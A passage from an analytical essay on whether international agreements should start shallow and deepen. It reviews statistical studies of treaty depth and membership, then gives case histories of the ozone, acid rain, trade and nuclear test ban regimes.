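A cleaner test would compare deep agreements that differ only in their enforcement. Downs says such a test is hardly feasible, because states usually attach penalties to deep agreements.

He and his colleagues also used the fifty agreements to compare two ways of building a regime. Fourteen had all the features that supporters of the transformational argument recommend, including soft initial duties and no coercive enforcement. Seven had grown by sequential admission and had much stronger enforcement. The median sequential agreement scored 53 per cent higher for depth than the median transformational one, and the difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements appeared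 to have achieved nothing.

The sequential agreements had also increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent. An agreement with ten founders would have about 41 members after growing at that rate. This counts against the prediction that states will refuse to join a strict institution they had no part in designing. However, a single agreement could account for much of the average. It would also be 308 per cent if six of the seven agreements had only doubled in size and the other had grown from 9 members to 149.

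The result for depth is harder to interpret because the two groups differed in membership, duties and enforcement. They may also have dealt with different problems. Mitchell argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that anyone comparing treaties must carefully consider the structure of the problems the treaties address. A few neighbouring countries that already agree can start with strict terms, while governments may settle for a weak universal treaty only because nothing better is available. The transformational agreements would then do worse on average even if governments had always chosen the best available strategy.

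The scoring and the sample add further uncertainty. Measuring change from the day of signing ignores existing trends and gives older treaties more time to show improvement. Downs calls the depth scale crude, and it has no natural unit, so a score 53 per cent higher does not mean that pollution fell by 53 per cent more. The sample leaves out treaties that never took effect and those the United States did not sign. Of the fifty agreements included, 29 belonged to neither of the groups being compared. Critics of the transformational argument also sorted and scored the treaties themselves.

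About ten of the fourteen transformational agreements had achieved something despite their soft beginnings. Some may have deepened over time, but each has only a single score, which cannot show when the change came or whether stricter rules contributed to it.

### When reluctant members weaken the terms

Gilligan supports his objection to sequential admission with a formal proof that admitting reluctant states need not weaken a treaty's terms if each member can have its own limit. In his model, each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants the others to emit nothing. One state proposes a treaty that sets a limit for each member, and the invited states accept or reject it. The proposer asks each invited state for the deepest cut that it will accept and carry out.

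Gilligan gives an example with five states. Four of them prefer to emit 1 unit each, and a more reluctant fifth state prefers to emit 2. The table shows what happens if only the first four make a treaty and what happens if all five do.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three keen states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
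| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state makes a smaller proportional cut than the others, but its participation leads the three keen states that did not write the treaty to cut more. Its cut makes them better off than they need to be to accept the treaty, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts. Each state's extra cuts also benefit the other two, so the proposer can tighten their limits again. The proof generalises this reasoning to show that adding a member never loosens the limits of the other invited states, although the proposer may keep some of the gain by loosening its own.

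The reluctant state would still prefer to stay out, emit 2 units and benefit from the others' cuts. In the model it cannot do this, because the treaty fails for that round if any invited state refuses. Real treaties usually take effect once enough states have ratified them, and Gilligan acknowledges this limitation of his model. His proof shows that a reluctant state can join without weakening the terms for others, but not that it will.

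The conflict returns when every member must have the same policy. The European Community set a common tariff on imports, which forced some members to raise theirs. When tariffs on frozen chicken rose, the United States retaliated, in what became known as the Chicken War. The Community's successor, the European Union, later set strict economic conditions for joining its single currency, and Gilligan suggests these may have been meant to keep out states that would have wanted higher inflation.

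### What attracts members

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006, then estimated how that number varied with the treaty's design, controlling for its subject and how long it had been open to ratification.

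| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not significant |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Assistance for any member | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

These results only partly support the transformational argument about how to attract members. Treaties without numerical targets attracted more members, as the argument's supporters would expect, but treaties without monitoring or enforcement and treaties that required unanimous decisions did not attract significantly more. Assistance for developing countries made a much larger difference than soft duties. According to these estimates, a treaty with both numerical targets and assistance would attract about five times as many members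 as one with neither.

That estimate is probably too high, because negotiators are most likely to offer assistance when they need developing countries to take part. Bernauer and colleagues say they cannot fully correct for this problem. They also think they may have underestimated how much specific duties discourage states from joining, since negotiators may weaken the terms before signing to attract more members. A treaty so demanding that negotiators abandoned it would not appear in the data.

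The features are also poor measures of depth. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had each feature, so a target that members would have met anyway counts the same as one that would force them to close factories. They accept that most of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may be "little more than nominal". Their finding that enforcement does not deter members may therefore apply only to weak enforcement.

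*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* notes that the few studies comparing institutions with one another have also found little evidence of a general trade-off between depth and number of members. One used expert surveys to measure cooperation in regional economic organisations and found no relationship between the two. Such comparisons do not rule out a trade-off that develops within an institution as it grows.

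### The growth of GATT and the WTO

The earlier finding that the trade regime became less effective as it expanded comes from a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade. Researchers can then test whether two members of an institution trade more than the model would otherwise predict. Data for 1948 to 2012 suggest that GATT increased trade between members by about 20 per cent when it had ten members. The effect was no longer statistically significant once GATT had about 60 members, around 1964. The WTO's estimated effect was about 48 per cent in 1995, when it had 98 members, and was no longer statistically significant by about 2005, when it had 148.

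*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* attributes this decline to decision-making by consensus. Each new member could block new rules, so governments could replace the tariffs they had given up with other kinds of protection. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. Entry requirements became tougher over time, which should have made the institution more effective as it grew, but if the estimates are right, this was not enough to preserve its depth.

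The estimates are somewhat uncertain. The 2021 draft of the paper repeats the analysis with a method that includes pairs of countries with no trade between them. The decline still appears for the WTO, but there is no clear effect for GATT at any size. The number of members in a given year is also the same for every pair of members, so it is hard to separate the effect of growth from other changes that made membership less valuable over the same period. For example, members' advantage would have shrunk if countries outside the regime had also begun to open their markets.

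The same draft contains some evidence of deepening. In separate analyses of the two periods, membership increased trade by an average of about 9 per cent under GATT and 21 per cent under the WTO, a statistically significant difference. The effect was larger under the WTO although it had far more members from the start than GATT had in its early years. A new agreement can apparently deepen a regime even if additional members weaken it afterwards.

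Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that larger groups have more varied preferences, which discourages deep cooperation in their first trade agreement. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If they are right, a broad membership makes it harder to start with deep terms but need not prevent the group from reaching them later. However, groups that negotiate a second agreement are probably those that were satisfied with the first, so a researcher estimating the chance of a deeper second agreement would also have to study the groups that stopped after one.

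### Do commitments constrain states or screen them?

A state that accepts a stricter commitment and keeps it might have behaved the same way without it. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about this in studies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement forbids members to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Members that were not ready to accept this rule could join under Article XIV, which let them keep existing restrictions for a transitional period. The IMF therefore offered its members an easy commitment first and a harder one later.

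Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict payments. She argued that these governments wanted to protect their reputations, and that pressure from competitive markets probably did more to make them comply than pressure from the IMF.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that these governments were already different when they signed. The IMF encouraged members to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, and to accept it only if they did not expect to need such restrictions again. Suppose 80 per cent of the governments that accept the article avoid restrictions, but 75 per cent of them would have done so without accepting it. The effect of accepting it is then five percentage points. If 40 per cent of the other governments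 avoid restrictions, comparing the two groups would overstate that effect as 40 points.

Researchers can allow for differences they observe, such as a country's income or growth, but a government's support for open markets is harder to measure. Von Stein used a statistical method designed to account for such hidden differences and found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that von Stein's method depended on strong assumptions about the hidden differences. They instead compared governments that had accepted Article VIII with similar ones that had not, and found that selection explained little of the gap in their behaviour. They also pointed out that a treaty can both attract states that are likely to comply and then make it harder for them to change course.

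Neither method settles the dispute, because matching similar countries leaves unmeasured differences in place, and a method that tries to account for hidden differences can give the wrong answer if its assumptions about them are wrong. Studies of whether environmental or arms treaties change behaviour have the same problem, often with less data.

If von Stein is right, most of the change in policy came before governments accepted the stricter commitment. The earlier stage may still have been useful, because members that kept restrictions under Article XIV had to consult the IMF regularly, and those consultations may have helped some governments to remove the restrictions. The debate over Article VIII is about the effects of the stricter commitment, so it does not settle whether the earlier stage helped lead governments to accept it.

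### Measuring change over time

Most of these comparisons record a treaty's design or effects only once, so they reveal little about whether it became deeper. They can also hide the most important sequences by counting a treaty and its protocols as separate agreements. The 211 agreements that Bernauer and colleagues studied include 68 protocols counted in this way. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for instance, appears as a treaty without targets, and the Montreal Protocol as a different agreement with them. To learn from such data how often a framework convention leads to a strict protocol, researchers would have to link the two and also count the conventions that never produced one.

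*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts the amendments and new members that 647 environmental agreements later gained, and finds more of both where the original agreement restricted trade. Such restrictions can build support for stricter rules by helping firms that sell cleaner products. They can also push other countries to join. After members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries, the shipowners pressed the governments of countries such as Belize, Honduras and Panama to join.

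The paper also cites research showing that treaties with a collective body and an amendment procedure are more likely to change, but it treats these features as enabling change rather than causing it. Many agreements never change. Governments have not amended the 1973 polar bear agreement, for example, although the Arctic has changed greatly since then.

These findings fit the argument that a first agreement needs some depth to change later incentives. But negotiators may include trade restrictions when they already expect to strengthen a treaty, in which case the restrictions would predict later amendments without causing them.

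The number of amendments is also a weak measure of depth. Governments have amended the whaling convention 70 times, yet its quotas failed to protect the whales. Correcting a detail, adding a species that nobody hunts and banning a profitable industry each count as one amendment. The paper says it measures only what treaty institutions produce, and that this output does not guarantee any improvement in the environment.

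Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, looked for changes in policy instead. They searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding, like the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. They found such goals in 80 treaties, which they grouped into eight regimes. They asked whether governments had begun to measure progress towards each goal and taken costly steps they would not otherwise have taken.

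The goals could have influenced policy in only two of the eight regimes, those on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer. Even in those two, Benveniste and colleagues conclude, the goals mainly encouraged governments that already wanted to act, or brought a few more into that group. The goals had little apparent effect on governments that resisted. Stronger policies elsewhere seemed to need changes in domestic politics, new scientific results, or incentives and pressure from other countries.

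This is some of the strongest evidence against the transformational argument, which depends on reluctant governments changing their minds. But it covers only the effect of a weak treaty's goals, which Benveniste and colleagues distinguish from the effect of the negotiating forums and monitoring that the treaty sets up. Regular meetings or shared research might still help where the goals do not. Benveniste and colleagues also relied on judgement, based on the history of each regime, to estimate what governments would have done otherwise.

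A better test of deepening would follow the same states and problem from the first agreement onwards and estimate at several dates how much the rules had changed behaviour. Even then, statisticians would have little to compare, because few regimes have clearly deepened. The acid rain and ozone regimes did, but both had new science and changing technology as well as a framework convention. To separate these influences, researchers have to look at what governments knew and wanted at each stage of the negotiations.

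## Case histories of agreements that deepened: ozone, acid rain and trade

The regimes on the ozone layer, acid rain and world trade all started weak and became much stricter. Bodansky and Diringer use all three as examples of how regimes grow when members gain confidence in them. But governments might have accepted the stricter rules because of outside changes, or because they had planned them from the beginning. The order of events in each case helps distinguish these explanations.

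### Ozone: from joint research to a phase-out

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to study the ozone layer together but did not limit any chemical. The text reproduced by the Centre for International Law lists subjects for joint research, including substitutes for the harmful chemicals. Its preamble mentions precautionary measures that some governments had already taken. The United States, for example, had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978.

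Two and a half years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and froze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Over the next five years they tightened the limits on CFCs twice.

| Meeting | Limit on CFC consumption in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | 1986 level from mid-1989, 80% of it from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
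| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996, apart from a few essential uses |

Under the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990), a country multiplies the quantity of each chemical by a score for how much ozone it destroys, then adds up the results. A country that uses 100 tons of a CFC with a score of 1 and 50 tons of another with a score of 0.6 has a total of 130. To get down to 80 per cent of that, or 104, it can give up 26 tons of the first or about 43 tons of the second, whichever is cheaper.

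The protocol also made it easy for members to tighten the limits. If they could not reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could lower the limits on chemicals already covered, provided they accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limits would bind every member after six months without ratification, including those that had voted against them. Members used this procedure in London and Copenhagen to phase out CFCs, but adding new chemicals required a slower procedure. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000) lists further revisions in 1995, 1997 and 1999.

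The 50 per cent cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the voting members, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Reluctant governments would therefore have needed a large majority to stop it, whereas in many treaties a reluctant minority can block stricter rules.

Much of this design fits the managerial school's approach. From 1990, members had to review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels had reported on the science, the technology and the costs. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. In London, richer members agreed to set up a fund to help these countries pay for alternatives. The 1987 text left members to decide at their first meeting how to treat a government that broke the limits. World emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen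 by more than 95 per cent.

However, these features belong to the Montreal Protocol, which already had numerical limits. The Vienna Convention took effect only in September 1988, a year after governments adopted the protocol, so its Conference of the Parties had not yet met when the protocol was adopted. UNEP organised the Montreal talks under a separate resolution that governments had passed in Vienna. That resolution and UNEP's staff probably did more to bring about the protocol than the convention's own institutions did.

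In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. They had been taking measurements there since the 1950s, so the convention did not lead to the discovery. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible when governments met in Montreal, but the finding may have made some governments more willing to act.

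### Did the Montreal cuts change anything?

Some economists doubted that the first cuts had much depth. Downs and colleagues quote a 1994 paper by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who argued that the protocol's reductions were ones that "polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". They also quote Scott Barrett's view that the protocol "may not have increased global net benefits substantially". They add that most of the emissions cuts came before governments ratified it.

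In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) uses two models to study what countries can achieve by treaty when no outside authority can enforce it. Both suggest that treaties can often do little. In the first, countries decide whether to join, members choose the terms and outsiders respond. The second is a repeated game in which countries must be willing to carry out their threats to punish cheating, because a threat will not deter anyone if countries would rather forgive a cheat and start again.

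In a simplified example, ten countries each gain 1 point from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, and a country loses *q*²/2 points by cutting *q* units. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because it would lose more than it gained from any further cut. If every country does this, each ends up with 9.5 points. Members of a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each cuts as many units as the treaty has members.

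| Treaty members | Points for each member | Points for a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If one of four members leaves, the other three reduce their cuts, but the country that left still gains because it saves most of its own costs. In this example, no treaty with more than three members can last. Those three get only 11.5 points each, although all ten countries could have had 50 each. By this reasoning, the Montreal Protocol's wide membership is a reason to suspect that it required little more than countries already intended to do.

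*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It uses data from about 30 countries to estimate how governments managed CFCs on their own, then projects that behaviour from 1988. It estimates that CFC production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the protocol.

The critics and this estimate could both be right, because they cover different periods. Rich countries might have halved their use of CFCs by 1998 without a treaty while production in poorer countries kept growing for decades. But the estimate may exaggerate the protocol's effect, because it extends past behaviour into a period when firms developed better substitutes, which some countries would probably have adopted without a treaty.

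If the critics are right that governments would have met the first limits anyway, the ozone regime is a better example of starting shallow than its admirers usually claim, since governments agreed to a complete phase-out three years later. But if substitutes had become cheap by then, the phase-out may not have been very deep either.

### Trade bans and substitute chemicals

Barrett assumes that outsiders can benefit from a treaty without contributing to it. The Montreal Protocol changed this by restricting trade with outsiders. Within a year of its taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them. From 1993, developing countries in the protocol could not export the chemicals to outsiders. Other members could, but every ton they sold to an outsider would count towards their own consumption limit. Members also planned to ban imports from outsiders of products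 that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

An outsider could escape the import bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits, so it had little to gain from staying out while continuing to use CFCs. In the example above, a country would gain 31.5 points by leaving a ten-member treaty, so it would stay if leaving meant losing more than that in trade.

According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, this pressure grew as each new member reduced the market left for outsiders, until the remaining countries had almost no choice but to join. Such a penalty is weak when a treaty has few members, so the first ones must have had other reasons to join. India, which had been planning to expand its production of CFCs, resisted at first. Rich countries won over developing ones partly by offering to share the cost and the new technology.

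The Montreal Protocol is a poor example of deep cooperation without penalties, because its trade rules were in the 1987 text, before members had agreed to phase anything out. But it is not a pure case of enforcement either, because the penalties and the aid influenced the same governments at the same time.

Downs gives more weight to substitutes. In 1985 the United States was the largest producer and consumer of CFCs. As evidence of the danger grew, big American chemical companies, including DuPont and Allied Signal, developed alternatives. They then had a reason to lobby for controls, which would force customers to switch to these alternatives. Downs treats this as an economic change that made the treaty possible.

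The treaty probably also helped to produce the substitutes. According to Inside Climate News, it assured chemical companies of a growing market for replacements, which encouraged innovation. The schedule agreed in 1987 suggests that much of the development was still to be done, since governments gave themselves almost eleven years to halve their consumption and promised to cooperate on research into alternatives. The United States may therefore have supported the first limits because early substitutes existed, and the limits then encouraged firms to develop the substitutes that made a phase-out affordable.

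Only the second part of that sequence counts as an agreement causing its own deepening, and that part began with binding limits. A promise by governments to exchange research would not have led a company to build a factory. The Vienna resolution might have persuaded some companies that limits were coming, but showing this would require company records from 1985 and 1986 that mention the resolution.

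Governments had also planned to go further. The 1985 resolution called for a protocol, and the protocol's preamble named the elimination of the chemicals as the "ultimate objective". This plan kept elimination on the agenda but set no date for it. Members agreed on a date in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992, when they knew more about the damage and the substitutes.

### Acid rain: from monitoring to emission ceilings

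Acid rain is a better test of a shallow first treaty, because its convention was in force for several years before most of its protocols. In the 1960s, scientists began to link sulphur emissions in continental Europe to the acidification of lakes in Scandinavia. Several governments doubted that pollution could do damage so far away. Studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed the link, and governments in Europe and North America signed the convention in 1979 (Isaksen 2018, *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*). They promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it as far as possible, but set no numerical targets.

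| Agreement | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 1979 convention | Try to reduce air pollution |
| 1984 Geneva protocol | Share the cost of monitoring |
| 1985 Helsinki protocol | Cut sulphur emissions to 30% below their 1980 level by 1993 |
| 1988 Sofia protocol | Return nitrogen oxides to their 1987 level by the end of 1994 |
| 1991 Geneva protocol | For most members, cut volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog, by 30% by 1999 |
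| 1994 Oslo protocol | Meet a separate sulphur ceiling for each country |
| 1999 Gothenburg protocol | Meet national ceilings for four pollutants |

The first agreement's most likely contribution to the later ones was its monitoring programme. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) describes the programme's three parts: collecting emissions figures, measuring air and rain quality, and modelling how pollution moves through the atmosphere. With this information, governments could estimate how much of the acid falling on their forests and lakes came from each neighbour. No country could have gathered the information alone, because it required data from all the others. Under the 1984 protocol, each member had to pay a fixed percentage of the programme's cost.

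But the basic science came before the convention, and some governments changed their minds because of damage at home. West Germany had resisted strict limits in 1979 but supported them from 1982, after reports that acid rain was killing its forests. Monitoring may have helped Germans understand the cause, but the damage was visible without it.

Britain, Ireland, Greece and Poland belonged to the convention but stayed out of its next step, the Helsinki protocol, which required the same percentage cut from every member. Nine years later, all four signed the Oslo protocol, which based each country's ceiling on the cost of cutting its emissions and the harm they did to sensitive ecosystems. This supports Gilligan's argument that reluctant states can join a treaty without weakening it if each state has its own duty.

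The new members may also have joined because the Oslo terms were easy. Isaksen describes a 2003 study by Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta, who simulated how far each country would cut sulphur emissions if it considered only its own interest. The Oslo targets were very close to those cuts, so by this estimate the protocol had little depth, although it was more sophisticated than Helsinki and covered more of the reluctant countries.

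### Did the Helsinki protocol reduce emissions?

Sulphur emissions fell sharply in the countries that ratified the Helsinki protocol, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the protocol was responsible.

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) studied how the 1985 Helsinki Protocol affected sulfur emissions in 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, allowing for governments having chosen whether to join. They found no discernible effect. Members had cut their emissions significantly, but apparently would have done so without the protocol.

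Aakvik and Tjøtta used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 to estimate the effects of the Helsinki and Oslo protocols. For each protocol, they measured how members' emissions changed after it and subtracted the change in other countries over the same period. In a 2007 draft, they estimated that the Helsinki protocol had reduced emissions by about 3 per cent a year, and the Oslo protocol by about 4 per cent.

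The published version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011), allowed each country's emissions to follow their own curved trend and found no significant effect from either protocol. This adjusts for the possibility that members' emissions were already on a different path, but Isaksen argues that it can also hide a real effect. Suppose a country's emissions are steady for twenty years and then fall steadily after it joins a protocol. A curve fitted to the whole period will bend downwards to follow the fall, so the calculation will treat most of the fall as part of the country's normal trend.

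Isaksen avoided this by comparing each member with its own "synthetic" country, a weighted average of countries outside the protocol, perhaps 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of another. Isaksen chose the weights so that the synthetic country's past emissions closely matched the member's. The data covered the whole world from 1970, so the comparison could include countries that the protocol was unlikely to affect. Isaksen left out Germany and the countries most affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union.

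The estimated effect depends on the starting date. Counting from 1980, members' sulphur emissions were 23 per cent below those of their synthetic counterparts after five years and 22 per cent below after ten, but the difference was small and not statistically significant when counted from 1987, the year the protocol took effect.

Isaksen prefers 1980 because governments had been discussing sulphur since the 1979 convention, and the protocol measured cuts from the 1980 level. A government that expected this could start cutting early and get credit for it. Isaksen acknowledges another interpretation, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more willing to ratify.

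The timing somewhat supports this second interpretation. Almost all of the gap had opened by July 1985, when governments could first sign the protocol. If the 1979 convention was responsible, it must have had a stronger effect on the countries that would later join Helsinki than on Britain or Ireland, which had also ratified it. It seems more likely that the keener governments cut their emissions first and then signed a protocol they were well on the way to meeting. Matching countries on their past emissions reduces this problem but cannot account for changes that began around 1980. France, for instance, was replacing oil and coal power stations with nuclear ones.

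There is better evidence that later protocols changed behaviour. Isaksen estimates that the Sofia protocol reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides by 11 per cent after five years and 18 per cent after ten. For volatile organic compounds, the estimated reductions are 15 and 20 per cent. These reductions are measured from only a year before each protocol, so there is less doubt about whether they came before or after it. The published version, Isaksen (2020), also concludes that all three protocols reduced emissions. The estimates may be too low, because countries outside the protocols could copy their neighbours' policies and technology.

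If so, a regime that began with monitoring eventually produced rules with some depth, even though the protocols had no strong penalties. This supports the managerial school. It does not show that the 1979 convention caused the later cuts, because researchers have tested how the protocols affected emissions but not whether the convention made governments more willing to sign them.

### Trade: from vetoes to near-automatic rulings

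The trade regime began with more substance than the other two. In 1947, 23 countries negotiated tariff cuts and recorded them in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They applied it only provisionally, because they expected an International Trade Organization to take over. The United States then refused to join that organisation, and GATT became the centre of the trade regime by default.

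GATT had weak enforcement from the start. A government could complain if another had deprived it of a benefit it expected from the agreement, even without an explicit breach. In the 1950s and 1960s, temporary panels of mostly officials heard these complaints and looked for an outcome both sides would accept. Either side could block a ruling. Members authorised sanctions only once in GATT's history.

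Governments often took advantage of the weak penalties for breaking trade rules. The United States limited imports of sugar, Japan restricted imports of beef and citrus fruit, and Canada restricted exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. Downs regards these violations as the natural result of combining ambitious rules with such weak penalties.

The rules became more detailed in the 1970s, when members adopted side agreements on subsidies, government purchasing and dumping (selling exports below their normal price). The largest change came with the Uruguay Round agreements of 1994, which reduced many of the remaining barriers and created the World Trade Organization (WTO).

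| Stage of a dispute | GATT | WTO, as agreed in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a ruling | Either side could block it | Adopted unless every member, including the winner, rejects it |
| Timing | Long delays | Panels must finish within 18 months |
| Appeal | None | A permanent Appellate Body |
| Retaliation | Needed the consent of the offender | Authorised unless the offender changes its policy, offers compensation or every member objects |

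The enforcement school sees the trade regime as evidence that states want stronger penalties before they accept deeper commitments. Downs says the negotiating history gives every indication that states would not have reached an agreement without stronger penalties. A government that opens its markets has more to lose if others cheat, so it has more reason to insist that cheaters cannot veto the penalties against them.

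Bodansky and Diringer attribute the same change to growing trust. In their account, GATT's panels gained great authority during the 1970s and 1980s, when governments could still block their rulings. By 1994, members had decades of evidence of how panels decided cases. The managerial school can add that it recommends better dispute settlement as a remedy for ambiguous rules.

The order of events fits both accounts. Trust in the panels came before compulsory rulings, as Bodansky and Diringer would expect. Governments also adopted the strongest penalties in the same package as the deeper commitments, which is what Downs would expect. Because they introduced the penalties and the clearer rulings at the same time, the trade regime cannot show which did more to sustain the new bargain.

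Pressure from outside the dispute system also played a part. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott, cited by Downs and colleagues, argue that the United States threatened unilateral retaliation to build support abroad for stronger multilateral rules. Other governments may have accepted near-automatic rulings partly because the United States would otherwise have judged their policies on its own.

Planning explains less of the deepening in trade than in the ozone regime. The founders of GATT wanted a strong organisation straight away but failed to get one, and they did not plan the 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization. GATT members did cut tariffs over half a century. By expanding trade, these cuts may have strengthened exporters who wanted further liberalisation, although falling transport costs and economic growth had similar effects.

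The deepening has also proved reversible. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can again prevent a final ruling by appealing. The estimates that GATT and the WTO each did less for trade as their membership grew suggest that a regime can also lose depth as it adds members.

### How much credit the first agreements deserve

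In all three regimes, some governments wanted more than the first agreement gave them. The Scandinavian countries pressed for limits on sulphur because other countries' pollution was damaging their lakes. The United States pushed for controls on CFCs and for stronger trade rules, and its market was large enough to make its threats matter. These governments' interest came before the modest first agreements, which gave them a place to keep pressing.

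The stricter rules also followed changes that made them more attractive or less expensive. Scientists discovered the loss of ozone over Antarctica, German forests began to die, and exporters gained from growing trade. The agreements had some influence on the exporters' gains but little or none on the ozone discovery or the forest damage. Substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the Montreal Protocol, because companies had begun to develop them before it but had much more reason to continue after it.

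The Vienna Convention deserves the least credit of the three initial agreements, because governments negotiated its successor before it took effect. The acid rain convention deserves more, since its members gathered information that no country could have collected alone. GATT probably contributed the most, because it lowered tariffs from the beginning and its panels gave governments long experience with the kind of decision they later agreed to make binding.

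The Montreal Protocol is the clearest example of one step making the next easier, although it was the second ozone agreement, after the Vienna Convention. It gave chemical companies a market for substitutes, put countries outside it at a disadvantage and let a majority tighten the limits without a new treaty. GATT and the Montreal Protocol both placed specific limits on governments, so neither was shallow in the way the Vienna Convention was, even if some governments would have met the first CFC limits anyway. Their histories are better evidence for starting with a limited agreement that affects what firms and governments do than for starting with a promise to cooperate.

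Countries could enforce the CFC rules with trade restrictions and the WTO's rules with retaliation, but the acid rain protocols had nothing comparable. Acid rain is also the case where researchers disagree about whether the first strict protocol changed anything. This pattern favours the enforcement school, but three cases are too few to establish it, and the later acid rain protocols seem to have worked reasonably well.

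These regimes are famous because they deepened, so they cannot show how often strict rules follow a weak start. Regimes that made much less progress had many of the same features, including regular meetings, shared research and a promise to negotiate further.

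## Case histories of first steps with limited sequels: nuclear testing and climate

Governments signed the first nuclear test ban in 1963 and the first climate convention in 1992 as steps towards stronger agreements. After decades of further negotiation, a ban on all nuclear tests exists but has never taken effect, and greenhouse gas emissions are still close to their record high.

A weak first agreement may relieve the public pressure that would have led to a stronger one. Critics say the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did this.

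### The partial test ban and its successors

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out most of their nuclear tests in the open air. Winds carried the fallout around the world, and scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained radioactive strontium, which collects in bones. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, says that protests about health and the environment led to the 1963 ban on such tests.

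The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. It has no inspectors, because the three founding members could already detect most explosions above ground with their own instruments. In the preamble, they said they wanted to end all tests for all time and would keep negotiating to do so.

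Instead, they moved their tests underground. States have carried out a little over 2,050 nuclear tests since 1945. About 1,500 were underground, and most of those took place after the treaty. The United States conducted about 800 underground tests in all and the Soviet Union about 500.

The partial ban still had some depth. Its three members never tested in the atmosphere again, although the Soviet Union had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history there in 1961. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Comparing them with the members probably overstates the treaty's effect, because France and China had started testing later and had less experience of testing underground.

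| Treaty | What it prohibits | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial ban, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests | In force since 1963 |
| Threshold treaty, 1974 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests | In force since 1990, between Washington and Moscow |
| Comprehensive ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Computer simulation and experiments without a nuclear explosion | Not in force |

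The 1974 treaty's limit was about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, so both superpowers could continue most of their testing. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, even this treaty was stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments about Soviet cheating. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to check its methods of estimating blast size, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

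Negotiators finished the comprehensive test ban only after the Cold War. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva could not reach the consensus it needed to adopt the treaty, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and France and China had each completed a last series of tests earlier in 1996. Much of the deepening therefore came before the treaty was adopted, and it mainly required these five states to continue a halt they had already begun.

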